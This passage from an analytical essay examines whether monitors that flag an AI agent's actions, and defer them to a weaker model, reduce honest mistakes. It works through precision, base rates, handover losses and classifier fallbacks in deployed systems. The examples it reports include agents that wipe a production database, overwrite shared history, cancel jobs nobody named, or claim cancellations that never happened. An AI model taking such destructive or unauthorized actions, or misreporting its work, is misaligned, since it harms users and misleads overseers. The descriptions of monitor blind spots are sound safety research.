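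Researchers reduced the damage by having the model produce fresh replies until at least four of six checkers approved one. Of 1,000 approved replies, 15.6% were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked reply. Their proof that more checking can make errors arbitrarily rare assumes that some correct reply wins approval more often than every wrong one. That condition may fail if the checkers share the model's misunderstanding, and the software would then keep requesting replies until the checkers approved a wrong action.

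The agent experiments by Vasudev and colleagues show how large the losses can be even when nobody tries to mislead the model. Their condition for intervening is that the agent's failure rate exceeds *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* here is the share of failing tasks that intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successful tasks that it ruins. This threshold has the same form as the break-even precision, but it applies to all tasks, including those the monitor never flagged.

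On GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 47% of the time on its own and 12% to 17% of the time with intervention. The success rates of two other agents fell by 3 to 11 percentage points. The benchmark had only 30 tasks, so the smaller drops are uncertain. MiniMax also did much worse with intervention on the larger question-answering benchmark, where the share of tasks it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

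In the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced on that benchmark, the monitor interrupted an agent that was already right in its first two steps. For example, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B had correctly identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. After the monitor interrupted it, the agent started searching. The monitor then interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

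In these experiments, the agent received only a warning that its action might lead to failure. A longer explanation, written by the agent's own model, helped Qwen slightly but hurt MiniMax, whose success rate was 64% without intervention, 37% with the short warning and 25% with the explanation. Qwen succeeded 51% of the time with the monitor and 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random. Most of the harm to Qwen therefore seems to have come from the interruptions themselves.

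Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a monitor that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on the question-answering benchmark by just 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish twice and always choosing the better result would raise it by 7 to 11. For a single command, the closest equivalent is to ask for two proposals and run one, which requires a reliable way to choose between them.

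Advice may do more harm to capable agents. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 comment on an agent's work while it ran. This raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. The larger agent had more correct work to spoil, and the comments may also have disrupted sound plans.

### Checking the facts before acting

An environment check can reduce both kinds of error because it gives the model new evidence. A query that finds 22 tables gives the model a specific reason to change the address, while one that finds none gives it a specific reason to keep its command despite the monitor's flag.

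Suppose checks reveal the fault in 30 of the 60 caught mistakes, and the stronger model then corrects 24 of them. Suppose the checks also clear enough of the 45 false alarms that the model spoils only one. The total would be 77 errors, made up of 40 missed mistakes, 36 caught but uncorrected ones, and one new one. These numbers are invented, but they show that a check can leave fewer errors than the retry in the table even if it finds nothing wrong with half of the caught mistakes.

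The check has to be able to detect the error. For example, querying a database can show whether it is empty, but not whether the user wanted a different column. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be tried harmlessly first. The check also has to be safe to run. In the migration incident, the command that wiped the database was one a user might reasonably have expected only to compare two schemas.

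The experiments in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* support telling the agent about a verified fault, but the checks examined tool results and finished totals, not actions before they ran. Telling the agent to use its calculator didn't clearly beat a fresh attempt, even though most of the mistakes were in arithmetic. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same broken result. In a small test with five runs of each kind of fault, retries corrected only agents that had drifted from their goal, in four of the five runs.

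### When a weaker model would still win

In the 1,000-action example, the stronger model's second attempt repairs 30% of the caught mistakes and spoils 10% of the false alarms. A weaker model that also spoils 10% has to repair more than 30% of the caught mistakes to do better. If it spoils 25%, it has to repair more than about 41%.

A weaker model could do better than another attempt by the stronger one if the stronger one has a persistent misunderstanding that the weaker one doesn't share. But seeing the weaker model sometimes succeed where the stronger one failed isn't enough to show this. Shi and Assunção give the example of two models, one with a 70% chance of solving each issue and the other with a 60% chance. After the first model fails, the second has a 60% chance of succeeding, but the first would have had a 70% chance on another attempt.

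In the data on seven recent models, when exactly one of two models solved an issue, the weaker one solved it 24.6% of the time. Chance could account for a share that large. In repeated runs of the two Llama models, though, the weaker model had a real advantage on some issues. When it did better on an issue in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. But it had a lasting advantage on only about 15 of the 522 issues. Such advantages might be more common for single actions, and deferral could exploit them if the monitor happened to flag those actions.

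Deferral may also suit a stronger model that reacts badly to objections, as MiniMax did, because the software doesn't ask it to reconsider. The stronger model still has to continue from an action it didn't choose, which might confuse it too.

Some apparent advantages of a weaker model come from the information it is given. If it is given only the task and the current state of the database, it may avoid a mistaken assumption that runs through the stronger model's history. The stronger model could be restarted with the same clean record. Deferral would look better than it is in a comparison where the weaker model gets a clean record or the monitor's objection, while the stronger model retries with neither.

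## How reliably monitors find honest mistakes

Deferring lowers the total error rate only if the weaker model's error rate on flagged actions is below the monitor's precision, which is the share of flagged actions that are actually wrong. The monitor therefore has to be precise about honest mistakes in ordinary use, where most actions are correct. Measured precision ranges from 100% in one simulated test to less than the agent's average error rate in another.

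### What a monitor can see before an action runs

Deferral needs a flag before the action runs, which rules out some common kinds of monitor.

| Type of monitor | What it reads | Earliest point at which it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The proposed command, or errors and values in the log | Before the action if the rule concerns the command, afterwards if it needs a result |
| Outcome judge (a language model) | The user's request and the agent's final reply | After the task has ended |
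| Step judge (a language model) | Each action and its result | Before the next action, if it runs during the task |
| Statistical alarm | The sequence of actions | Before the action |

An outcome judge couldn't have stopped the migration command, because the database would have been gone before the agent wrote its reply. A step judge could read the command in time, but researchers often test step judges on finished runs, where later events can reveal an earlier fault.

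A statistical alarm learns which actions usually follow one another in correct work. A common version, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), scores how surprising each action is. It subtracts the average from each score, adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. Because it detects unusual behaviour, it can also flag correct actions.

A monitor can also act in time but lack the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and recompiles a program. Depending on a file in the project, the command may remove only the build files or also the source code and its history. A monitor that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases, so it can't flag the harmful one more often than the harmless one.

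Their system, Caper, runs the command before judging it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated copy of the working environment), runs the command in the container with the network switched off, and summarises which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

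Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked the necessary command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. Giving the approving model a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocking, while giving it the observed effects reduced both.

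If a monitor like this caught 90% of harmful commands and blocked 1% of harmless ones, its precision would be about 83% when one command in 20 was harmful. But the sandbox might not have shown the full effect of the migration command. If the production database was on another machine, Caper would have recorded an attempt to connect to it but not the deletion of the 22 tables. Caper could also easily approve a command that creates the wrong column, because it looks for effects beyond the user's request.

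### Planted faults and their clean originals

A monitor can appear to detect mistakes well just because it flags many runs, including correct ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures this by pairing faulty runs with correct ones. The correct runs come from a script that handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi copied these runs and planted one fault in each copy, such as skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount or adding an invented promise to the reply. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. The fault changed the outcome in 125 of the faulty runs (a "loud" fault), and in the other 175 the customer still got the right outcome (a "silent" fault).

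The outcome judge, running on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones, but also 33% of the clean runs. To separate detection from a general tendency to flag runs, Mohammadi subtracted the judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its rate on their faulty copies. The difference was 39 percentage points for loud faults and only 5 for silent ones.

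Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. The outcome judge saw the same text with and without these faults, so it couldn't detect them. Its recall on them still ranged from 34% to 76%, and from 20% to 26% when Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model.

The same model did much better as a step judge. It flagged 98% of loud faults, 77% of silent ones and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction to check each step accounted for part of this. In a later test, the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. It flagged faults that left the reply unchanged at a rate 69 points above that for their clean originals, compared with 100 points when it was told to check each step. The model was weakest on invented promises. It caught one wording all 8 times but caught three others in only 1 of 42 cases. For instance, it accepted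 a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

The table shows how precision changes when faults are rarer than in the test set. Mohammadi reports precision at a 5% fault rate for the outcome judge and the larger step judge. The other precision figures follow from the published rates.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | Precision in the test set | Precision if 5% of runs are faulty |
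|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome judge | 61% | 33% | 85% | 9% |
| Step judge, 14 billion parameters | 86% | 0% | 100% | 55% to 100% |
| Step judge, 8 billion parameters | 99% | 100% | 75% | 5% |
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 100% | 49% to 100% |

The last column is also the upper limit on *w*. With the outcome judge's flags, deferring lowers the total error rate only if the weaker model gets fewer than 9% of the flagged cases wrong. With random flags, the limit would be 5%, so the judge's flags allow only a slightly weaker model. The smaller step judge flagged nearly everything, so its flags were no better than random ones.

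The larger step judge would allow deferral to a much weaker model, but how much weaker is uncertain. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, deferral lowers total errors only if the weaker model is wrong on fewer than 55% of flagged cases. If the true rate is zero, deferral can't add errors. A model that gets 70% of flagged cases wrong would therefore help if the rate is zero and hurt if it is 3.6%. When Mohammadi had the step judge vote three times on each run, it flagged one clean run in 100, and that single false alarm reduced precision at a 5% fault rate to 82%.

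These judges all read complete runs, so the weaker model would have to redo the whole task whenever a run was flagged. A judge that checked each step during the run would see less and might do worse.

### Cheap rules on an agent's own mistakes

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a purely rule-based monitor on agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. One layer stopped the task after a second failed tool call. Another stopped it if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. The whole monitor typically took 7 microseconds per task.

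Gurram checked whether the stopped tasks would have gone wrong by comparing them with a separate run without the monitor. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 56% of all answers in that run were wrong. Among the 139 tasks stopped for failed calls, 85% were wrong, so deferring them would have helped if the weaker model got fewer than 85% of them wrong. Among the 62 stopped by the number check, only 24% were wrong, partly because the check flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. On three open-weight models, 30% to 45% of the tasks the monitor stopped were wrong, against average error rates of 43% to 55%, so the monitor did no better than stopping tasks at random.

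Even the 85% is doubtful, because it comes from a text-matching rule that compared the agent's answers with stored reference answers, which described the task without giving the correct result. Gurram later built a validator that recomputes what the tools should have returned. On the 475 tasks it could check, 70% of GPT-4o-mini's unmonitored answers were wrong. They were wrong on 54% of the 186 tasks the monitor had stopped and on 80% of the 289 it had let through.

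Here, a precision of 54% means that the monitor selected tasks the agent was unusually good at. A weaker model would have to get nearly half of those tasks right for deferral to match the agent's accuracy. Some of the difference may be chance variation between the two runs, since repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of the labels.

The rule about failed calls mostly caught a problem with the test software, which showed agents the general format of a tool call but not which parameters each tool accepts. Once the software listed the parameters, the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs.

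The rule also missed mistakes in which the call was valid but the value was wrong. Gurram changed one value in the agent's first call, for example from London to Manchester. This raised the share of wrong answers from 52% to 75%, but in a replay the rule fired about as often with the change (3.2% of runs) as without it (3.5%). The production address in the migration command was a similar mistake, a valid address in the wrong place. A rule could catch the wrong city by comparing it with the user's question. The same check would be harder for the migration, because a user who asks for a schema repair probably won't say which address to use as the shadow database.

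### Detection on complex tasks

The monitors in *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) watched simulated people doing household tasks, so the results may not carry over to software agents. The simulated people made errors modelled on those of people with cognitive impairments, such as forgetting to stir the coffee. The study is still useful because the monitors had to judge each action without seeing what came next, as they would in deferral.

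Given one episode with an error and one without, the best trained monitor rated the faulty one as more suspicious 84% of the time on simple tasks, 80% on medium ones and 57% on complex ones. Guessing would give 50%. The 57% figure comes from only 88 episodes. Complex tasks also have more steps, and each episode's score was that of its most suspicious step, so a correct episode had more chances to receive a high score.

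If monitors of AI agents get worse in the same way, their flags on hard tasks would be little better than random, and deferring the flagged actions to a weaker model would probably add errors.

Other monitors in the study raised far too many alarms. CUSUM did so in 81% of correct episodes. Another monitor used a planning program and treated an action as a possible mistake if it made the remaining plan longer. It raised alarms in 62% of correct episodes, because people often do a task properly without taking the shortest route.

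Leading language models with reasoning on gave their first alarm at the right step in 42% to 50% of faulty episodes, but they also raised alarms in 30% to 77% of correct ones. If one episode in 20 contained an error, a 30% false-alarm rate would mean that at most about 15% of flagged episodes were faulty, even if the model caught every error. Human reviewers gave their first alarm at the right step in 73% of the faulty episodes that had an error before the end, and raised alarms in 17% of correct ones. The results for both the models and the reviewers come from only 60 episodes.

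The best trained monitor was good at noticing when somebody opened an irrelevant cupboard and took nothing. Its accuracy was close to chance when somebody used the wrong object or tool, such as a fork instead of a spoon. In these mistakes, as in the migration, the action was normal and only its object was wrong.

### Monitors in deployed agents

Published error rates for monitors in deployed agents seem to be rare. Anthropic says it tuned the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode to catch both overeager behaviour and misjudged targets. The published 83% recall was measured only on overeager actions, so it doesn't show how often the classifier catches a misjudged target.

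In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history, which the request doesn't mention. These cases would never reach a weaker model, because the classifier lets them through.

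The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so when an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier also can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. In the migration case, the classifier's input would have included the address but might not have shown that it belonged to the live database. Anthropic has since added some facts about the environment to that input. For instance, the classifier now receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code.

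Newer tests provide little evidence about precision. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic and gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened version. If the classifier catches more attacks partly because it blocks more actions of every kind, its precision could have fallen.

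besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result from a stress test with deliberately vague requests, which it summarises second-hand. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and 22 of the 111 acceptable actions. Thus 55% of the blocked actions were unauthorised, compared with 56% of all actions, so blocking actions at random would have worked about as well.

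Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier. Of the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the requests were unclear about what the user wanted, and another Claude model judged the actions, with some human checking. But vague requests are a common source of honest mistakes, and the test suggests that auto mode's low false-alarm rate on everyday work may not hold for them.

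### From the test set to live use

Test sets usually contain a high proportion of mistakes, because researchers would otherwise need a huge number of cases to measure recall. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of mistakes and 10% of correct actions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision, the share of flagged actions that are mistakes, is 90%. If 5% of the agent's actions are mistakes, precision is 32%, and at 1% it is about 8%. Deferring to a weaker model that gets half of the flagged actions wrong would therefore reduce total errors on the test set but increase them at the 5% and 1% mistake rates.

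Gurram's most favourable figure needs the same correction. Precision was 85% and the average error rate was 56%, so a flag multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 4.5. If an equally informative monitor watched an agent that was wrong 5% of the time, its precision would be about 19%.

This correction assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in live use, which they may not. Mohammadi checked this by having Qwen2.5 handle 60 support cases itself. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 cases, and in each one the agent had stopped too early. The step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In most of the cases it missed, the agent ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the planted ones.

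The step judge also flagged 4 of the 47 cases that had passed the checks, though it had flagged none of the 100 clean scripted runs. Its precision on these cases was 60%, and with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to about 22% if only 5% of cases had faults. That may be too low, because in all four flagged cases the agent had repeated a call, a kind of fault the checks can't always detect. The sample is also small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

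Clean test runs can also be too uniform to measure false alarms. Mohammadi added a rule that the agent must use its tools in a set order. The rule caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, and it raised no false alarms on the scripted runs, which all followed that order. When the model ran the agent instead of a script, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 cases that had passed the other checks. A real agent can do a job correctly in a different order, so a developer needs correct runs from the actual agent to measure false alarms.

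### Monitors built for misuse

A monitor designed to catch misuse looks for signs such as stolen credentials, data sent to strangers or disabled security controls. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong column name or a badly rounded price, usually shows none of these. The monitor may then flag wrong actions no more often than correct ones, in which case deferring the flagged actions would be no better than deferring random ones.

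Anthropic's classifier shows some of this difference, even though its designers had accidents in mind. It missed 17% of the real overeager actions but 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised. The sample of real actions is small, but an attempt to send passwords to an unknown website is easier to recognise as wrong than a deletion the user might have wanted.

A monitor that catches most dangerous mistakes may still do little to lower the total error rate. Suppose an agent makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the monitor flags 83% of the dangerous mistakes and 0.4% of all other actions. It would flag about 48 actions, including about 8 dangerous mistakes and 2 ordinary ones. Deferring these actions would lower the total error rate only if the weaker model got fewer than about 21% of them wrong. Even if it got them all right, total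 errors would fall only from 500 to about 490. Deferring could still be worthwhile because of the harm it prevents, for example if the 8 dangerous mistakes would have destroyed databases.

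## What happens when a weaker model takes over in practice

For deferral to reduce errors, the monitor has to find the stronger model's mistakes, and the weaker model has to do better from the flagged step onwards than the stronger one would have done. It also has to do this in a task that another model started. Most published tests measure handovers, which are riskier than replacing a single action because the weaker model also takes over steps that no monitor flagged.

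### How flags add up over a task

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of steps, independently of one another, and the first flag hands the rest of the task to the weaker model. About 39% of 50-step runs then have at least one flag, so the weaker model finishes those runs. It chooses about 22% of all steps, compared with 1% if it replaced only the flagged actions. If the monitor flags 10.5% of steps, as in the original example, the weaker model finishes more than 99% of runs and chooses over four-fifths of the steps.

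After a handover, the weaker model's error rate on ordinary steps matters as well as its rate on flagged ones. Suppose again that the stronger model errs on 10% of steps and the weaker one on 25%, with the 1,000 actions split into 20 runs of 50 steps. If the monitor flags 1% of steps, about 8 runs pass to the weaker model, which then chooses about 210 steps besides the 8 flagged ones. Even if every flag marks a real mistake and the weaker model corrects all 8, total errors rise from 100 to about 124.

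Even with a low false-alarm rate, many long, harmless sessions can end up with the weaker model. Anthropic's auto mode blocks 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If each block handed the task to a weaker model, which auto mode doesn't do, a session of 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of ending with that model.

Real flags probably come in clusters, which reduces the number of handovers and changes which tasks they affect. If half of all tasks are never flagged and the other half are flagged on 2% of steps, the average flag rate is still 1%, but the weaker model finishes about 32% of runs instead of 39%. All of those runs come from the flagged half, which may well be harder.

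### Finishing another model's coding task

The most detailed measurements of handover come from *The Handoff Tax*, which switched models at preset steps on the 500 programming issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The weaker model wasn't told that another model had done the earlier work. There were seven switch points, set separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the stronger model's solo runs had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had ended. The scores cover only tasks still in progress at the switch.

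| Share of tasks solved | Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Handover with the full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Handover with the stronger model's summary | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Handover with only the edited files | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |

With the full record, the handover lowered performance by about 10 percentage points for the Claude pair and 5 for the GPT pair. Both weaker models still did much better than when they worked from the beginning, so they made good use of the work they inherited.

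Removing the record but keeping the edited files lowered success by a further 5 or 6 points, a statistically significant drop for both pairs. Without the record, the weaker models also took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch as they did with the stronger model's summary, presumably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had learned. In these runs, losing the record outweighed any benefit of freeing the weaker model from the stronger one's mistaken assumptions, though most of the runs had probably not gone wrong by the time of the switch.

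The loss was larger on harder tasks. For the Claude pair, it was about 8 points on easy tasks, 10 on medium ones and 23 on hard ones when the weaker model received the full record. The hard group averaged only 27 tasks at each switch point, and *The Handoff Tax* treats the breakdown as exploratory. If the pattern holds, it weakens the case for deferral, because flagged actions may occur mostly in hard tasks.

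The timing of the switch mattered when Haiku took over from Opus, but hardly at all when Luna took over from Sol. Haiku kept 35% of Opus's advantage over it after an early switch and 61% after a late one, while Luna kept about four-fifths of Sol's advantage at either time. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, the first fault typically came 18% of the way through, so a monitor that catches the first fault would often hand over early, perhaps before any of the switch points tested here.

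How much of the stronger model's advantage remains after a weaker model takes over also depends on the kind of task. In a set of conversations where the user reveals the requirements one at a time, Haiku kept only 31% of Opus's advantage. In these conversations, the model that takes over is the first to see the complete task, so it has to do the decisive part itself. On questions that require long web searches, Luna kept 57% of Sol's advantage.

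None of these switches depended on a flag, so they resemble switches triggered by random flags. On average, Opus failed 24% of the runs when left alone, and Haiku failed 34% after taking over. A handover would help only if a monitor picked out runs that were going much worse than average.

How much worse depends on how many runs the weaker model can complete that the stronger one would have failed, which can't be determined from the averages. Suppose Haiku completed one in five of the runs Opus would have failed. The averages then imply that it also failed about one in five of the runs Opus would have completed, so a handover would break even only if Opus would have failed about half of the flagged runs. If Luna likewise completed one in five of the runs Sol would have failed, it failed about 9% of the runs Sol would have completed, and the break-even share is 31%.

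These rates could also be different after a flag, because the record the weaker model continues from would more often contain a mistaken assumption along with the useful work. If the flagged action is an isolated slip, the handoff should do less damage, because the rest of the record is sound.

Returning control to the stronger model after one action avoids most of the compounding, but the stronger model then has to build on a step it didn't choose. *The Handoff Tax* also tested switches from the weaker model to the stronger one. Opus solved 69.2% of the tasks that Haiku had started, compared with 79.2% when it worked alone. It solved 72.4% when it saw only Haiku's edited files. Haiku had taken 47 steps on average before the switch, so a single replaced command presumably does much less harm.

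### Replacing only the last turn

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) come closer to replacing a single action in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They paired nine models in every combination and ran 200 conversations on each of two tests. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions in a row about a passage. In Multi-IF, it has to follow instructions that accumulate over three turns, such as instructions about length or required keywords.

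The baseline for each result is the second model's score when it wrote the whole conversation. GPT-5-nano, a small model, met all the Multi-IF instructions 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two turns. Part of this gain may reflect Sonnet's better early turns, because the score covers all the accumulated instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, did nearly 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano, and Gemini 3 Flash did 6 points worse after GPT-5-mini. The switch made a statistically significant difference in 18 of the 72 pairings on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

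CoQA scores how far an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. On a scale of 100, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.6 and GPT-5-nano 68.9. When GPT-5-nano answered only the last question, after Gemini had answered the earlier ones, it scored 73.1. Gemini's earlier answers closed a little under half of the gap between the two models. For deferral, the more relevant comparison is with Gemini answering the last question too, which scored 5.5 points higher.

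The CoQA results also suggest how a second model picks up earlier mistakes. Khraishi and colleagues found that the second model sometimes kept to the first model's answers instead of rereading the passage, which stayed in view throughout. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points when it followed GPT-5-nano. A weaker model could likewise adopt the first model's mistaken belief that a production database is a test copy, even with a configuration file in the history that shows otherwise.

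### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback to Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Fable 5 adds classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 can respond instead. Mythos 5's performance is therefore a good indication of how Fable 5 would have done if it had answered the flagged requests itself.

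The classifiers target misuse, so a flag is little evidence that the model is about to make an honest mistake. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned them to be cautious and that harmless requests sometimes trigger them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a downgrade to Opus 4.8 after the question "What is protein?" Tests of Fable 5 on legitimate tasks therefore mainly show how much false alarms worsen results.

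The arrangement also differs from deferral because its classifiers check prompts rather than proposed actions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes classifiers that screen each prompt before Fable 5 receives it. When a prompt is flagged, there may be no proposal from the stronger model to compare with the weaker model's answer.

The clearest measurement comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line coding tasks. Anthropic ran each model five times on every task, for 445 trials each. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93, a safety refusal switched the rest of the run to Opus 4.8. If a typical trial took 50 steps, flagging about one step in 200 would produce that share.

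In the other trials Fable 5 was effectively the same model as Mythos 5, so the drop of 3.7 points should come from the 20.9% that were handed over. By the formula for the new error rate, the extra error per handed-over trial is 3.7 divided by 0.209, or about 18 percentage points. Over all trials, Opus 4.8 was 5.3 points behind Mythos 5. A developer who used that average gap to predict the effect of the fallback would have expected a drop of about 1 point.

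The classifiers may have flagged tasks on which Opus 4.8 is unusually far behind. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does far better than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits for security flaws. If the handover itself did no harm, the three scores would imply that Opus 4.8 was 18 points behind on the flagged tasks and only 2 points behind on the rest.

Alternatively, taking over partway through may have caused some of the loss. If Opus 4.8 was 5.3 points behind on every kind of task, the handover would account for the other 12 points. This explanation seems less likely, because the weaker models in *The Handoff Tax* did better when they continued another model's work than when they started from scratch. But those models took over at preset points, while Opus 4.8 took over wherever a classifier fired.

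Chance could also explain much of the difference. The 3.7-point drop has a sampling error of roughly two points. Dividing that by 0.209, the share of trials handed over, gives a sampling error of nearly ten points on the estimate of 18, so the data are also compatible with an extra error of 5 points per handed-over trial. If the classifiers flagged the same tasks on every attempt, the estimate is based on only about 19 tasks. Scores also vary between testers. GPT-5.5 scored 81% in one organisation's run and 83% in Anthropic's run of the same configuration.

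### Other tests of the same fallback

The fallback made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%, or on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where they scored 80.3% and 80%. Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by 7 points on Verified and 11 points on Pro, both larger gaps than on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 probably lost so little because ordinary bug fixes seldom look like misuse, so few tasks reached Opus 4.8.

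A later change to Fable 5 shows what more false alarms can do. Anthropic withdrew the model for a time, then brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. Mercor runs APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark with two kinds of task.

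| Share of tasks solved | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| Debugging from production data | 69.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% |

On the debugging tasks, Fable 5 lost 19 points of its 26-point advantage over Opus 4.8, whose figures come from Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. If Opus 4.8 was also 26 points behind on the flagged tasks, the classifier must have sent it nearly three-quarters of all the debugging tasks. If the classifier sent fewer, the loss on those tasks averaged more than 26 points. Mercor doesn't report the share of tasks flagged, and the two versions might differ in other ways.

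An honest mistake in debugging a live system can also do serious damage. A developer who relied on these flags to prevent accidents would have handed much of that debugging to a model that solves far fewer of the tasks. The new classifier barely changed results on Mercor's tests of office work, where Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks after its return, compared with 246 before.

The *Agents' Last Exam* benchmark tests agents on longer professional jobs, such as preparing financial workbooks or machine-tool instructions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and that the completion rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those that moved to Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), lists a combined pass rate of 22.0%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 alone.

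The reported 35% share doesn't fit the other figures. If 35% of tasks had moved to Opus 4.8, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% requires a share of about 15%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The 35% may come from a different count or a different set of tasks.

With 152 public tasks, a 15% share would be about 23 tasks, of which Opus 4.8 completed about four. This sample is too small to show whether it did better or worse than usual. Agents also failed most of these tasks whichever model they used, which limits how many successes a handover could turn into failures. That limit is higher for newer models, since Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a best pass rate of 45.9% on a revised set of 122 tasks.

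### Refusing, falling back or going ahead

The same fallback can look like a great success or a slight loss, depending on what it is compared with. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, many of which set off Fable 5's classifiers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI's figure falls to 55.56% if every refusal counts as a failure.

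The fallback cut the error rate to 7%, from 44% when the requests were refused. It may have raised the error rate slightly compared with letting the stronger model answer, because Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, 0.9 points higher. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the two organisations may have run the test differently.

Even if the difference is real, accuracy fell only slightly on the flagged questions. Opus 4.8's correct answers alone made up 38% of the test, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share. A drop of 0.9 points on the whole test therefore means a drop of at most about 2.4 points on the flagged questions, far below the estimate of 18 for Terminal-Bench. Each science question stands alone, so Opus 4.8 didn't have to take over half-finished work, and it could evidently answer most of the questions it received.

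The right baseline for judging the weaker model depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to catch misuse, the developer has already ruled out the stronger model, so the alternative is a refusal, and almost any competent weaker model does better than that. For a monitor meant to catch honest mistakes, the weaker model must do better than the original action or a second attempt. Fable 5's 38-point gain on GPQA Diamond is therefore no evidence that deferral would reduce honest mistakes.

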